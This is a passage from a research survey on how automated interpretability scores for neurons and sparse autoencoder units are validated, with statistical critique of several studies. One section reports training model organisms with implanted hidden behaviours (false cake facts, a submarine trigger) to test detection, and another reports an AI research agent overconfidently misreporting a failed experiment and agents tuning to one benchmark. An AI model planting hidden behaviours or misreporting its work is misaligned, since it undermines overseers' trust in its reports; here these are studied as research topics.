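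In all three tests, people confirmed that a unit's strongest examples are coherent, meaning that they share something recognisable. Someone trying to understand a network usually wants more. They may want to predict the unit's activations on ordinary inputs, to know its causal role (what it does to the network's output), or to get help with a task, such as finding why a model keeps making a certain mistake. Coherent top examples do not guarantee any of these.

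### From coherent examples to predictable activations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the highest-scoring explanations from OpenAI's method. They counted about 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL with a score of at least 0.8, more than the roughly 1,000 OpenAI had reported, and sampled 300 at random. They read each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron activates above zero on every phrase that fits the description and on no others.

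A claim of this kind can fail in two ways, so the researchers tested each neuron with two sets of sentences. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence, to see whether the neuron would activate. For the second, the researchers searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the explanation. A manual check found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and the researchers excluded the faulty and ambiguous ones.

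The explanations had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, meaning that neurons failed to activate on more than a third of the phrases that fit their explanations, and half of the phrases that did activate them did not fit. One neuron, explained as activating on days of the week, activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. It was zero when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations do carry information. But the original scores did not predict which of the 300 explanations were better, as their correlation with F1 was −0.1. This may be partly because every neuron in the sample had scored at least 0.8, so the scores varied little.

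Such explanations can score well because random excerpts rarely contain near misses, and OpenAI tested each neuron on only five of them, along with the five that activated it most. Huang and colleagues work out the odds for a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If a fraction $q$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the probability that the mistake shows is

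$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q.$$

For $q = 0.001$, that is 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, an explanation with a precision of 0.5 can get a perfect score.

OpenAI had claimed only a good fit to a neuron's top texts. The audit tests a stronger claim and counts any activation above zero. It also gives rare phrases the same weight as common ones, so precision on ordinary text would probably differ. Still, someone who sees a neuron labelled "days of the week" will expect it to activate on "Thursday", and can't tell from the score that it doesn't.

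*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), a scoring method meant to catch more of these errors. In a yes-or-no test on random texts, a rare unit may never activate, and then any explanation that predicts no activation gets a perfect score. When the test is to predict activation on a ten-level scale, the scale runs up to the unit's maximum, so one extreme value can put most of the other activations in the same few levels.

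DAME instead tests whether a language model can rank texts by how strongly they activate a unit, using only an explanation of that unit. A language model writes the explanation from the unit's 20 most activating texts, which are then left out of the test. The remaining texts are used to form three groups of 20, with high, medium and low activations. Each of 20 questions shows one text from each group, and the score is the share of questions with all three texts in the right order. Guessing gives an average score of one in six, or 16.7%.

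The researchers tested DAME on 80 synthetic units. Each unit had a correct explanation and a false one that swapped the high and medium activations, so both predicted the same answers to a yes-or-no test. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 units. Ten-level prediction did so for 67, and yes-or-no scoring for at most 22.

A raw accuracy still needs something to compare it with. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* defines the evidence for an explanation $e$ of unit $i$ as a lift,

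$$P_i(e) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_e(z), y_i(z))\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_0(z), y_i(z))\big],$$

where $z$ is a test item, $y_i(z)$ is the unit's true behaviour on it, $p_e$ is the prediction made with the explanation, $p_0$ is an uninformative prediction, and $s$ scores a prediction against the truth. The published DAME results are raw accuracies, with no baseline subtracted. An accuracy of 61.8%, for instance, is a lift of about 45 percentage points over guessing. The proper baseline may well be higher than 16.7%, because a model with no explanation could guess that a text with an unusual word activates a unit more than a bland one does.

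The first word in DAME's name refers to the share of an SAE's total activation that a unit contributes. For unit $i$ with activation $f_i(x)$ on input $x$, the dominance is

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

Dominance is very uneven across units. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 units, the ten most frequently active ones contribute a median of 7.8% of all activation, but a plain average over units gives them almost no weight. The researchers therefore compared units by dominance in more than 600 SAEs. Accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and did not appear in two of the seven SAE designs, but it means the units people meet most often are slightly harder to explain than the average suggests.

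The same small language model, Mistral 7B, wrote the explanations and ranked the texts, so its blind spots could affect both steps. The gap remained when GPT-5.6 Sol was used as a second explainer and judge on six SAEs. DAME also leaves out any unit that activates on fewer than 80 of the sampled texts, because it needs that many to fill the groups. Many of the rare units that motivated the method fall below this threshold.

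### Test items that give away the answer

A scorer can also do well without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a preprint from October 2026, reports a simple way to do this on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE units. The study covers 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen units of an SAE for GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia cuts its activating examples to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the middle (ninth) token in 91.3% of them. In a fuzzing test, the highlights therefore nearly always include the ninth token in activating texts but hardly ever in non-activating texts.

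This makes it possible to ignore the explanation and the words and answer "yes" whenever the ninth token is highlighted. This rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on activating and non-activating texts) of 97.9%. The language models in the stored runs, which had read the explanations, reached 83.8%.

The 97.9% is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it highlighted. The author reconstructed the highlights from the program's code and had to infer which version was used. If the highlights in non-activating texts fell at random positions instead, the rule would get 88.0% and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, a margin that could be due to chance. A second rule avoids this problem because it uses only the number of highlights, and it gets 96.9%. Non-activating texts have 3.6 highlights on average, and activating texts have 1.9.

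Removing one cue can leave another. EleutherAI's current scoring program no longer centres its texts by default, but it highlights the same position in every non-activating text, and a rule based on that position gets 97.8%. In OpenAI's data for simulation scoring, the cue is the order of the texts, because each neuron's file lists the five most activating ones first. Predicting activation throughout those five and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. GPT-4's input didn't include this order, so its simulations can't have used it.

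The correlation can be high without any skill at the level of tokens, because it mixes two abilities. One is picking out the texts that activate the unit, and the other is picking out the tokens within a text. They combine as

$$r = r_{\text{text}} \sqrt{u \hat u} + r_{\text{token}} \sqrt{(1-u)(1-\hat u)}.$$

Here $r_{\text{text}}$ is the correlation between the true and predicted average activations of whole texts, and $r_{\text{token}}$ is the correlation between the deviations from those averages. The quantity $u$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between texts, and $\hat u$ is the same share for the predictions. Predicting each text's true average activation for every token in it would give a correlation of exactly $\sqrt{u}$. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, $\sqrt{u}$ averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160.

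None of this proves that existing scores are wrong, since a cue in the data does no harm unless scorers use it. Very few stored items can be used to test whether they did. Each of three language models judged 11 activating texts with no highlight in the middle and correctly accepted nine or ten of them. The models also rejected all five non-activating texts with a highlight there, so they do not seem to have relied on the position of the highlights. But they were more accurate on units where counting highlights worked well, with rank correlations of about 0.3, so the study does not establish whether they used the count.

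The author also ran a preregistered test of whether the cues change how units rank. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers instead of writing text, simulated activations for 49 units on two kinds of text. Its average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets to 0.331 on natural passages cut at random positions, with 44 of the 49 units scoring lower. The rankings stayed fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.732, so the test did not show that the cues distort them. But with 49 units from a single SAE, it may have been too weak to detect an effect. The drop in average score is also hard to attribute to the cues alone, because the natural passages were longer and included a larger share of random text.

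A scorer trained on such data is more worrying. The author trained a small network on Neuronpedia's snippets to predict activations from an explanation and a text. It scored 0.526 on new units, but an identical network trained without explanations scored 0.438. The network trained with explanations scored only 0.193 on natural passages. Language models prompted to act as scorers have had no comparable chance to learn the cue.

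Two comparisons show whether a scorer actually uses the explanations. One gives it explanations that belong to other units. On the natural passages, Jev's score then fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and that of an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both had been using them. The other reports the best rule that ignores the explanation alongside every score. It is also possible to build better test items. If the highlights in activating texts have the distribution $P_+$ and those in other texts have $P_-$, no rule that uses only the highlights can have a balanced accuracy above

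$$\frac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Drawing all highlights from the same distribution makes it zero and reduces every such rule to 50%. The study derives this remedy but does not try it out.

### Understandable units in untrained networks

Even if the test items are sound and the explanation predicts the activations, the unit may show nothing about what the network has learned. Zimmermann and colleagues tracked the MIS of a ResNet-50 during training and found that it was substantially above the chance level of 0.5 before training began. A filter with random weights still reacts more to some colours and textures than to others, so its most activating images probably look alike, and an image-similarity model can match them. People could probably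 match them too, in which case the score is correct but the unit is trivial.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) systematically compares SAEs trained on Pythia language models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on three randomised versions of each model. The first version replaced all weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The second did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input and output. The third was the model before any training. A control kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

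For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters explained 100 randomly chosen units and scored the explanations by fuzzing. The reported score is the probability that a correctly highlighted text gets a higher rating than an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the largest model tested, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores throughout the network, while the control stayed near chance. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results for the two models rechecked. On the one-billion-parameter model, a very small SAE with four active units per token reconstructed the model's activations clearly worse than the standard SAEs did, but its explanation scores were about the same.

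The examples suggest why random networks do so well. One unit from a fully randomised model activates on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another, from a model that kept its embeddings, activates on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". To measure this pattern, Heap and colleagues added up each unit's activation on every distinct token $v$ in its top examples, converted the totals to shares $p_v$, and computed the entropy

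$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

A unit that activates on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy was generally lower in the randomised models than in the trained ones. In the trained models it rose from early to late layers, as expected if later units represent more abstract concepts.

Random weights don't destroy this structure, because they treat the same input in the same way every time. Suppose that an activation $x$ is a mixture of a few active features $z$ out of many, so that $x = Dz$ for some matrix $D$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

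$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a mixture of the same features in new directions, and an SAE may be able to recover them. Real networks also have non-linear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can even make activations look sparser than the inputs were. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is no evidence that SAEs find anything of interest in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing. The scores of trained and randomised models differed more in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues report that Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference for one-layer transformers in 2023. Single units also show a difference. Some units of the trained models activate on many different tokens and still have explanations that score well, while in the randomised models scores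 tended to fall as the variety of tokens, measured by entropy, rose.

Heap and colleagues recommend running a randomised network as a routine baseline. This measures what training adds, whereas shuffling the explanations keeps the network fixed and measures what the explanation adds. A unit that activates on "Stark" would easily pass the shuffling test if its explanation named the token. The kind of randomisation also matters. Models from before the first training step differed more from the trained models than re-randomised ones did, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights. They are therefore a weaker baseline, and using them makes the trained model look better than it should.

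### What the unit does in the network

Even a learned and predictable unit may have little effect on what the network does. Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between inputs. The prompt "The year after 2023 is" should lead the model to answer 2024. If a neuron really represents years, replacing its activation with the one it has when the prompt contains "college" instead of "2023" should stop the model from giving the right year. In general, for a base input $b$, a source input $s$ and the neuron's activation $z$ on the source, the explanation predicts

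$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big).$$

Here $M(s)$ is the model's full state on the source, $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ is its state on the base with neuron $a$ set to $z$, and $\tau$ extracts the behaviour of interest, such as whether the next token is the correct year.

Huang and colleagues found that the neurons had little to no causal effect, even those whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. This is stronger evidence against the explanations than the precision and recall figures, but redundancy among neurons could also account for it. If many neurons encode the year, the others can compensate for a change in one, and the test will find no effect even though that neuron contributes. Huang and colleagues think it likely that the important structure is spread over many neurons. If so, the choice of single neurons as the unit is as much at fault as the explanations.

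SAE units are meant to solve this problem, but a good description of when they activate can mislead about their effects too. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes two units from an SAE for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. One activates on "the", the other on possessives such as "whose". They activated 316 and 57 times in total but only seven times together, so accurate explanations of the two would have nothing in common. The researchers then added each unit's output direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where both units were naturally inactive. Adding either direction made the same target word, "aim", more likely, and the two directions' overall effects on the output were nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.943.

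Causal tests are harder to automate than tests of activation. Huang and colleagues need a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right, because otherwise a failure could reflect the model's own error rather than a flaw in the explanation. Naming the year that follows a given year is one such task. It is hard to think of one for a neuron explained as "verbs related to movement or running out of something", one of the explanations they audited. Ablation scoring needs no such task, but it measures how much of a neuron's influence the simulated activations preserve, not whether the network uses the concept named in the explanation.

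### Whether anyone can use it

Someone with a practical problem cares about units only as far as they help solve it. To detect a particular concept in a model's activations, they can train a classifier on labelled examples, which gives a standard for judging units that doesn't depend on how readable they are. According to the literature survey in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, numerous studies found that SAE units do worse than supervised methods on tasks with known concepts. The survey also describes a counterargument by Kenny Peng and colleagues (2026), who argue that these tasks don't test what SAEs are for. An SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas a classifier needs someone to name the concept first.

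If they are right, usefulness depends on the task as well as on the unit. The unit for "Stark" is easy to understand and could help someone searching for that string, but a text search would be faster. A unit with a vague explanation and a moderate score might be the only clue to an unexpected behavior in the model. A score computed from the unit alone can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't account for what the person already knows. To test usefulness, researchers would have to give the explanations to one group of people but not another, then compare how well each group does the task. That would bring back the expense that automated scores were meant to avoid, but researchers could use a small sample to find out whether units with higher scores help people more.

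## Testing hypotheses with a cheap score

A researcher who pays participants for every measurement has to choose a hypothesis first and spend the budget on testing it. With a cheap score, the researcher can instead score every unit in every available network, look for patterns, and then form new hypotheses. Statisticians call this exploratory research, as opposed to confirmatory research, in which the researcher chooses the hypothesis and the test before collecting the data.

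Exploration turns up many patterns that are accidents. Suppose a researcher compares interpretability with 20 properties of networks, none of which has any real effect, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. If the 20 tests are independent, the probability of accepting at least one property is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Testing the same networks again would reproduce the pattern even if it arose by chance, so the researcher needs new networks to find out whether it is real. A fast score makes it practical to test those too.

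### A survey of 835 image models

Zimmermann and colleagues used the MIS this way after validating it against human answers. They scored every unit outside the first and last layers of 835 image models, 825 of them from a public library called timm. That came to more than 70 million units, or about 84,000 per model. All the models had trained on ImageNet at some stage, but they differed in design and in their other training data.

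Models that classified more accurately tended to have less interpretable units. In the published paper, the Pearson correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average MIS is −0.50 in the text and −0.54 in the figure, and the rank correlation is −0.55 or −0.59. Accuracy accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation between models. The 2023 human study of nine models had found no relation between accuracy and interpretability. GoogLeNet had the highest average MIS of all 835 models. Input image resolution made no apparent difference.

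The models' average scores differ mostly because of their worst units. The best units are about equally good everywhere, with a 95th percentile of roughly 0.95 in most models. In the models with the widest spread, the scores form two clusters. The larger one resembles the scores of other models, and the smaller one lies just above 0.5, where the machine is nearly guessing. If most of a model's units average 0.90 and the rest average 0.55, about 29% must be in the low cluster for the model to average 0.80. A researcher who sees this might ask why some models have so many units that make no sense, rather than why accurate models are harder to understand in general.

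Layer types differed too. Linear layers scored highest, followed by convolutional layers and then by BatchNorm and LayerNorm, two kinds of layer that rescale activations. Zimmermann and colleagues note that these differences are small and reach statistical significance because there are so many scores. To see how little significance means at this scale, suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and that each layer type has a million units. The standard error of the difference between two averages is then

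$$0.1 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.00014.$$

A difference of 0.0005 would be more than three standard errors from zero, and so highly statistically significant, but on the matching task it amounts to one extra correct answer in 2,000.

Even this calculation exaggerates the evidence, because units from the same network resemble one another. If $N$ units come in groups of $m$ per model, and a share $\rho$ of the variance in scores lies between models, the units carry as much information about the overall average as

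$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 70 million units, 84,000 per model and $\rho = 0.1$, that is only about 8,300. Scoring more units in the same models would barely raise the number.

More units don't help with confounding either, because timm wasn't assembled as an experiment. BatchNorm is common in convolutional networks and LayerNorm in transformers, so comparing the two layer types partly means comparing two kinds of network. Accuracy is confounded too, because the more accurate models are often newer, larger and trained on more data. If transformers were more accurate and had lower MIS on average, pooling them with convolutional networks would produce a negative correlation even if accuracy and MIS were unrelated within each group. The collection also contains many close relatives, including at least twelve versions of ResNet-50, so the 835 models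 don't provide 835 independent pieces of evidence. Comparing models only within families would remove some of these problems.

The score also varied with depth. From input to output, the average started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily and dropped again in the last tenth. Zimmermann and colleagues summarise this as deeper layers being more interpretable, with a correlation of 0.85 for convolutional and linear layers. They found no such trend for GroupNorm, another kind of normalisation. They calculated the correlations from the averages of 30 groups of layers, which removes the variation within each group, so depth alone would predict a single layer's score much less well than 0.85 suggests.

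The idea of superposition implied, before anyone computed a score, that wider layers should have more interpretable units. Scores did rise with width in convolutional and linear layers, with a Pearson correlation of 0.94 and a rank correlation of 0.70. But these figures come from only five groups of layers, and a rank correlation of at least 0.70 would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The trend in BatchNorm layers was weaker. Zimmermann and colleagues treat the result as a hint that widening layers makes a model easier to understand, but they warn that width may be correlated with other factors such as depth. Training one design at several widths, with everything else fixed, would isolate the effect of width.

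### An unsettled question about sparse autoencoders

Zimmermann and colleagues also used the MIS to test whether the units of Gated SAEs, a modified design, are easier to understand than those of standard SAEs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who proposed the design, could not afford to collect enough human judgements to find out. Zimmermann's team trained both kinds of SAE, in several sizes and levels of sparsity, on one layer of GoogLeNet. Gated SAEs offered a better trade-off between sparsity and preserving the network's accuracy, but the MIS did not differ systematically between the two designs, and neither had a clear advantage over the original layer.

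The original layer already had an average MIS of 0.912, which left little room for improvement, so the researchers tried a layer of ResNet-50 that averaged 0.854. SAEs with ten times as many units as the layer reached between 0.892 and 0.922, depending on how strongly training penalised activity. All eight settings beat the original layer, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best one. The first experiment alone would have suggested that SAEs don't make image models more interpretable. Because the score is fast to compute, the researchers could find out within the same study that the effect depends on the layer. But two layers are very few, and nobody has shown these SAE units to people.

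### Scores during training

Researchers can also use the MIS to follow a single network through training. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and computed its MIS after each one. The average MIS jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined as accuracy rose. That peak exceeds the average of any of the 835 finished models.

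The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, because these help a little with many categories. Blue makes a fish more likely, for example. They suggest that later training replaces these detectors with complex ones that people find harder to recognise. Images for units whose scores had dropped sharply were consistent with this explanation. But the researchers formed the hypothesis after seeing the curve and looked for support in the same network. A stricter test would be to predict which kinds of unit will drop in score, then check the prediction in new networks trained from different random starting weights.

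The training run is also relevant to the survey, because design and data stayed the same throughout and so cannot explain why the score fell as accuracy rose. Longer training could explain the drop, because training time increased along with accuracy and the run provides no way to separate their effects.

In the workshop version of their paper, Zimmermann and colleagues attributed most of the first-epoch jump to the last BatchNorm layer in each block of the network. This exploratory finding disappeared from the published version, which reports only that later layers improved more than earlier ones, and that BatchNorm and convolutional layers did not differ in general. One possible cause is that many implementations of ResNet start with the last BatchNorm layer of each block set to zero, so its units are constant and have no meaningful score until training begins.

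### People and six vision transformers

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used human participants and came to a different conclusion about accuracy. They compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained to classify labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3) or from images with text (CLIP and SigLIP).

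The researchers trained an SAE on the last layer of each model. To choose which units to test, they took the three SAE units that contributed most to the model's prediction for each image in a fixed set of 559. Participants saw a synthetic visualisation of a unit, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it responded in each photograph. In one experiment they clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the unit to respond, and in the other they described the unit in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

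For the clicks, let $p$ be the share of pixels in the new image with a heatmap value no higher than the one clicked, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the image's average heatmap value. A click above the average scores

$$s = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu},$$

and a similar formula maps clicks below the average to values between 0 and 0.5. If 60% of the pixels are below the average and a participant clicks on a pixel hotter than 90% of them, the score is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3/0.4 = 0.875$. Tying 0.5 to the average makes it possible to compare units that respond in one small spot with units that respond over half the image.

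A CLIP model measured how well each written description matched the image regions that activated the unit (plausibility), and a text model measured how similar different participants' descriptions were (agreement). The human study therefore relies partly on automated scores. Replacing CLIP with six other models gave similar plausibility results, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.94.

The median click score was 86% for ViT-B, 80% for ViT-S, and between 71% and 80% for the four foundation models. All four also had significantly lower plausibility and agreement than ViT-B. Participants often did not notice the difficulty. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click and agreement scores.

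None of the three measures correlated significantly with ImageNet accuracy (−0.48 for clicks, −0.60 for plausibility and −0.48 for agreement, with p-values between 0.21 and 0.33). They also did not correlate significantly with performance at dividing images into regions or at telling which parts of an image belong to the same object. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent.

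Their figures for ImageNet are almost the same as those from the survey of 835 models, but a study of six models measures such a correlation less precisely. With six models, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in six. The approximate 95% confidence interval around −0.48 runs from −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are consistent with a strong negative relation, no relation or a moderate positive one. Colin and colleagues acknowledge the low statistical power.

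If the 835 models were independent, the interval around the survey's correlation of −0.50 would run from −0.55 to −0.45. Counting them as only 50 independent families widens it to between −0.68 and −0.26, which still excludes zero. The human study therefore does not contradict the survey on ImageNet accuracy. The evidence against a general trade-off comes from the object-grouping task, where all three correlations were between −0.12 and 0.12, but six models are too few to establish that there is no such trade-off.

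The studies might have disagreed for good reasons even with larger samples, because they measured different things.

| | Zimmermann and colleagues | Colin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 835 image models of many designs | Six vision transformers |
| Units | Original units, such as neurons and channels | SAE units |
| Layers | All except the first and last | The last representation only |
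| Judge | An image-similarity model | People, with machine scoring of their descriptions |
| Task | Match two images to reference sets | Click on a place in an image, or describe the unit |
| Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | −0.50 to −0.59 | −0.48 to −0.60 |

The choice of units could matter a great deal, because the models in the survey differed mainly in their worst units. If those units were polysemantic, an SAE could split them into understandable ones, and the survey's negative relation might disappear. The choice of layers could also matter, since the survey left out the last layer and found that scores drop near the end of a network.

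Colin and colleagues also criticise the matching task that the MIS automates. They repeated it for two of the models from 2023 but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, because they could still rule out the query that resembled the weakly activating references. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 exceeded its baseline by more, about 27 points against 23 for ResNet-50.

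The MIS rewards the same strategy. If the positive references carry no information, both queries resemble them about equally, and the difference that determines the score reduces to

$$D \approx s(q^-, E^-) - s(q^+, E^-).$$

This is positive whenever the negative query looks more like the negative references than the positive query does. A model whose units share easily recognised negative images could therefore score well even if people can't tell what activates the units. Subtracting the baseline may overcorrect, because someone with good positive references has less need to rule out the wrong answer. But the baseline takes little compute to measure. Computing the MIS for all 835 models with mid-ranking images as positive references would show whether the score is still related to accuracy after the correction.

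Of the properties Colin and colleagues tested, locality predicted interpretability best. Locality measures how much a unit's response is concentrated in a small part of the image, and it correlated with clicks at 0.91, plausibility at 0.99 and agreement at 0.82. Models that group objects into broad categories as people do were also more interpretable, with correlations of about 0.85 on one of two datasets.

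These results are less secure because they come from many comparisons. Nine properties and three measures give 27 correlations, and if none were real, about 1.4 would still be expected to reach significance at the 5% level by chance. Six did, but the three measures are closely related, so they count as fewer than three independent confirmations. After the simplest correction (Bonferroni), which divides the 5% threshold by 27, only the correlation between locality and plausibility remains significant. The 2023 study had found no reliable link for a similar measure, but it compared single units rather than models. Locality can be computed without people, so it would be easy to compare with the MIS on hundreds of models.

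### Comparing ways of training a language model

Automated measures can also compare training methods for language models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare ways of training model organisms. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show an unusual behaviour, so that they know what an interpretability method ought to find. The measures show how well an interpretability method can uncover that behaviour from the model's activations, rather than scoring single units.

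The researchers used three behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. They used seven training methods to instil each behaviour in two small language models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it. With repeats and variations, this gave 61 models. They trained another 96 models to imitate the outputs of other models (distillation).

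A model that shows its behaviour more often might be easier to catch, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, within six percentage points in nearly all cases. They also asked a language model that did not know the behaviour to guess it from ordinary outputs. It did fairly well on some of the submarine models, so the researchers left those out of the main results.

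The researchers then applied four measures. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, was asked to describe what was unusual. In steering, the researchers added the average difference between the altered and original models' activations while the model wrote, and another language model guessed the behaviour from the text. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens translated activations into likely words. For the oracle and the lenses, the researchers estimated how high a score could get by chance by judging each group's results against the other groups' behaviours.

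The training method made a large difference, but the ranking of methods changed with the behaviour, the base model and the measure. For example, mixing unrelated text into the training data clearly lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, clearly raised it in two and left it about the same in four, so any one comparison could have been misleading. Earlier work by Julian Minder and colleagues had found that this mixing reliably makes a behaviour harder to detect.

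Two patterns were more consistent. When the researchers included the behaviour in the OLMo models' original preference training, instead of adding it afterwards, the oracle and steering nearly always did worst or second worst. Distillation had an even clearer effect. The oracle identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in models distilled from trained ones, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models, and the drop occurred for every behaviour and both base models.

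Szablewski and colleagues also repeated the training on the cake facts with the data in two other orders, and the scores changed little. This suggests that random variation in training does not explain the differences between methods. But the cake models scored low in the first place, so their scores had little room to vary. The thousands of judgements about these models also cover only three behaviours and two base models, so a claim about training methods in general rests on at most six combinations.

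### Agents that iterate against a score

An AI agent can even propose the hypotheses. It changes a method, computes the score, keeps the change if the score improves, and tries again. This requires a score that is fast and not too noisy. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that existing benchmarks for SAEs on language models are too noisy to distinguish between SAE designs. They built artificial activations from known features that overlap, occur together and form hierarchies, as researchers expect of real ones. Because the features are known, a program can check directly whether an SAE unit activates when its feature is present. The resulting F1 score isn't an interpretability score, because it doesn't measure human understanding, but the research loop would be the same with one.

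In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (March 2026), Chanin describes leaving Claude Opus 4.6 running against this benchmark. In each round, the agent chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes on one GPU, and wrote a report. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97, matching a supervised classifier whose score he had assumed was the ceiling. A commenter who had given the same task to other Claude agents reported 0.989, using a different improvement.

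Some of the ideas came from Chanin or his code, and Claude found others in the literature, including LISTA, an algorithm from 2010. A standard SAE estimates in a single step which units should be active, and Claude used LISTA to refine the estimate over a few more steps. With more than three steps, the SAE reproduced the activations better but matched the true features less well. *SynthSAEBench* includes a similar case, in which SAEs built on matching pursuit improved their reconstructions by exploiting noise without learning the true features. Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so either change could have looked like an improvement there.

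Chanin could not show that the gains carry over to language models. LISTA with the original step size seemed to break on them, and with smaller steps he could not tell improvement from noise. Testing a single change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing. He suspects that Claude tuned its methods to the one synthetic model, and he plans to use a varied set of synthetic models. Claude was also too confident in its conclusions. In one round, it reported that an idea did not work when a bug had kept the experiment from testing anything.

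Another commenter warned that agents may build on improvements that are only noise, because they can try far more ideas than people. If 100 changes have no effect and random variation between training runs has a standard deviation of 0.005, the best of the 100 will appear to improve the score by about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.0125. An agent that keeps this change and builds on it can repeat the process and report steady progress. Noise of that size can't explain a rise from 0.88 to 0.97, but it could account for some of the smaller steps along the way. Repeating the runs with new random seeds would expose a lucky result, but detecting adaptation to one synthetic model would require testing on a different one.

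Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, keep the search apart from the final test. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the unit that best represents it among the 131,072 units of an SAE. It writes its own test texts, sees which units they activate, and submits one unit. The evaluation uses texts that the agent has never seen, including traps such as English sentences about Portuguese. The score for selectivity is

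$$100 \times \max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1),$$

where AUROC is the probability that the unit activates more on a text with the concept than on one without it. Guessing gives zero.

The best of ten agents scored 92.9 for selectivity, close to the 98.9 for units that experts chose. The steering score measures whether adding the unit's direction makes the model write about the concept, and here the best agent scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' units. The agents could measure activations during their search but not the effects of steering, and some of the experts' units came from a public list of units chosen for steering. The steering gap may therefore be due more to what the agents could test than to their skill.

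Tan and colleagues' overall score is the average of selectivity, steering and a measure of how prominently the unit activates compared with the expert's choice. The experts' units score 85.6 and the best agent, Kimi K3, scores 65.8. The next two agents are within 0.8 points of Kimi K3, too close to rank the three given the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues also found that agents could design texts to rule out wrong candidates but often misread the resulting measurements, much as Claude misread its failed experiment.

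### Confirming a pattern

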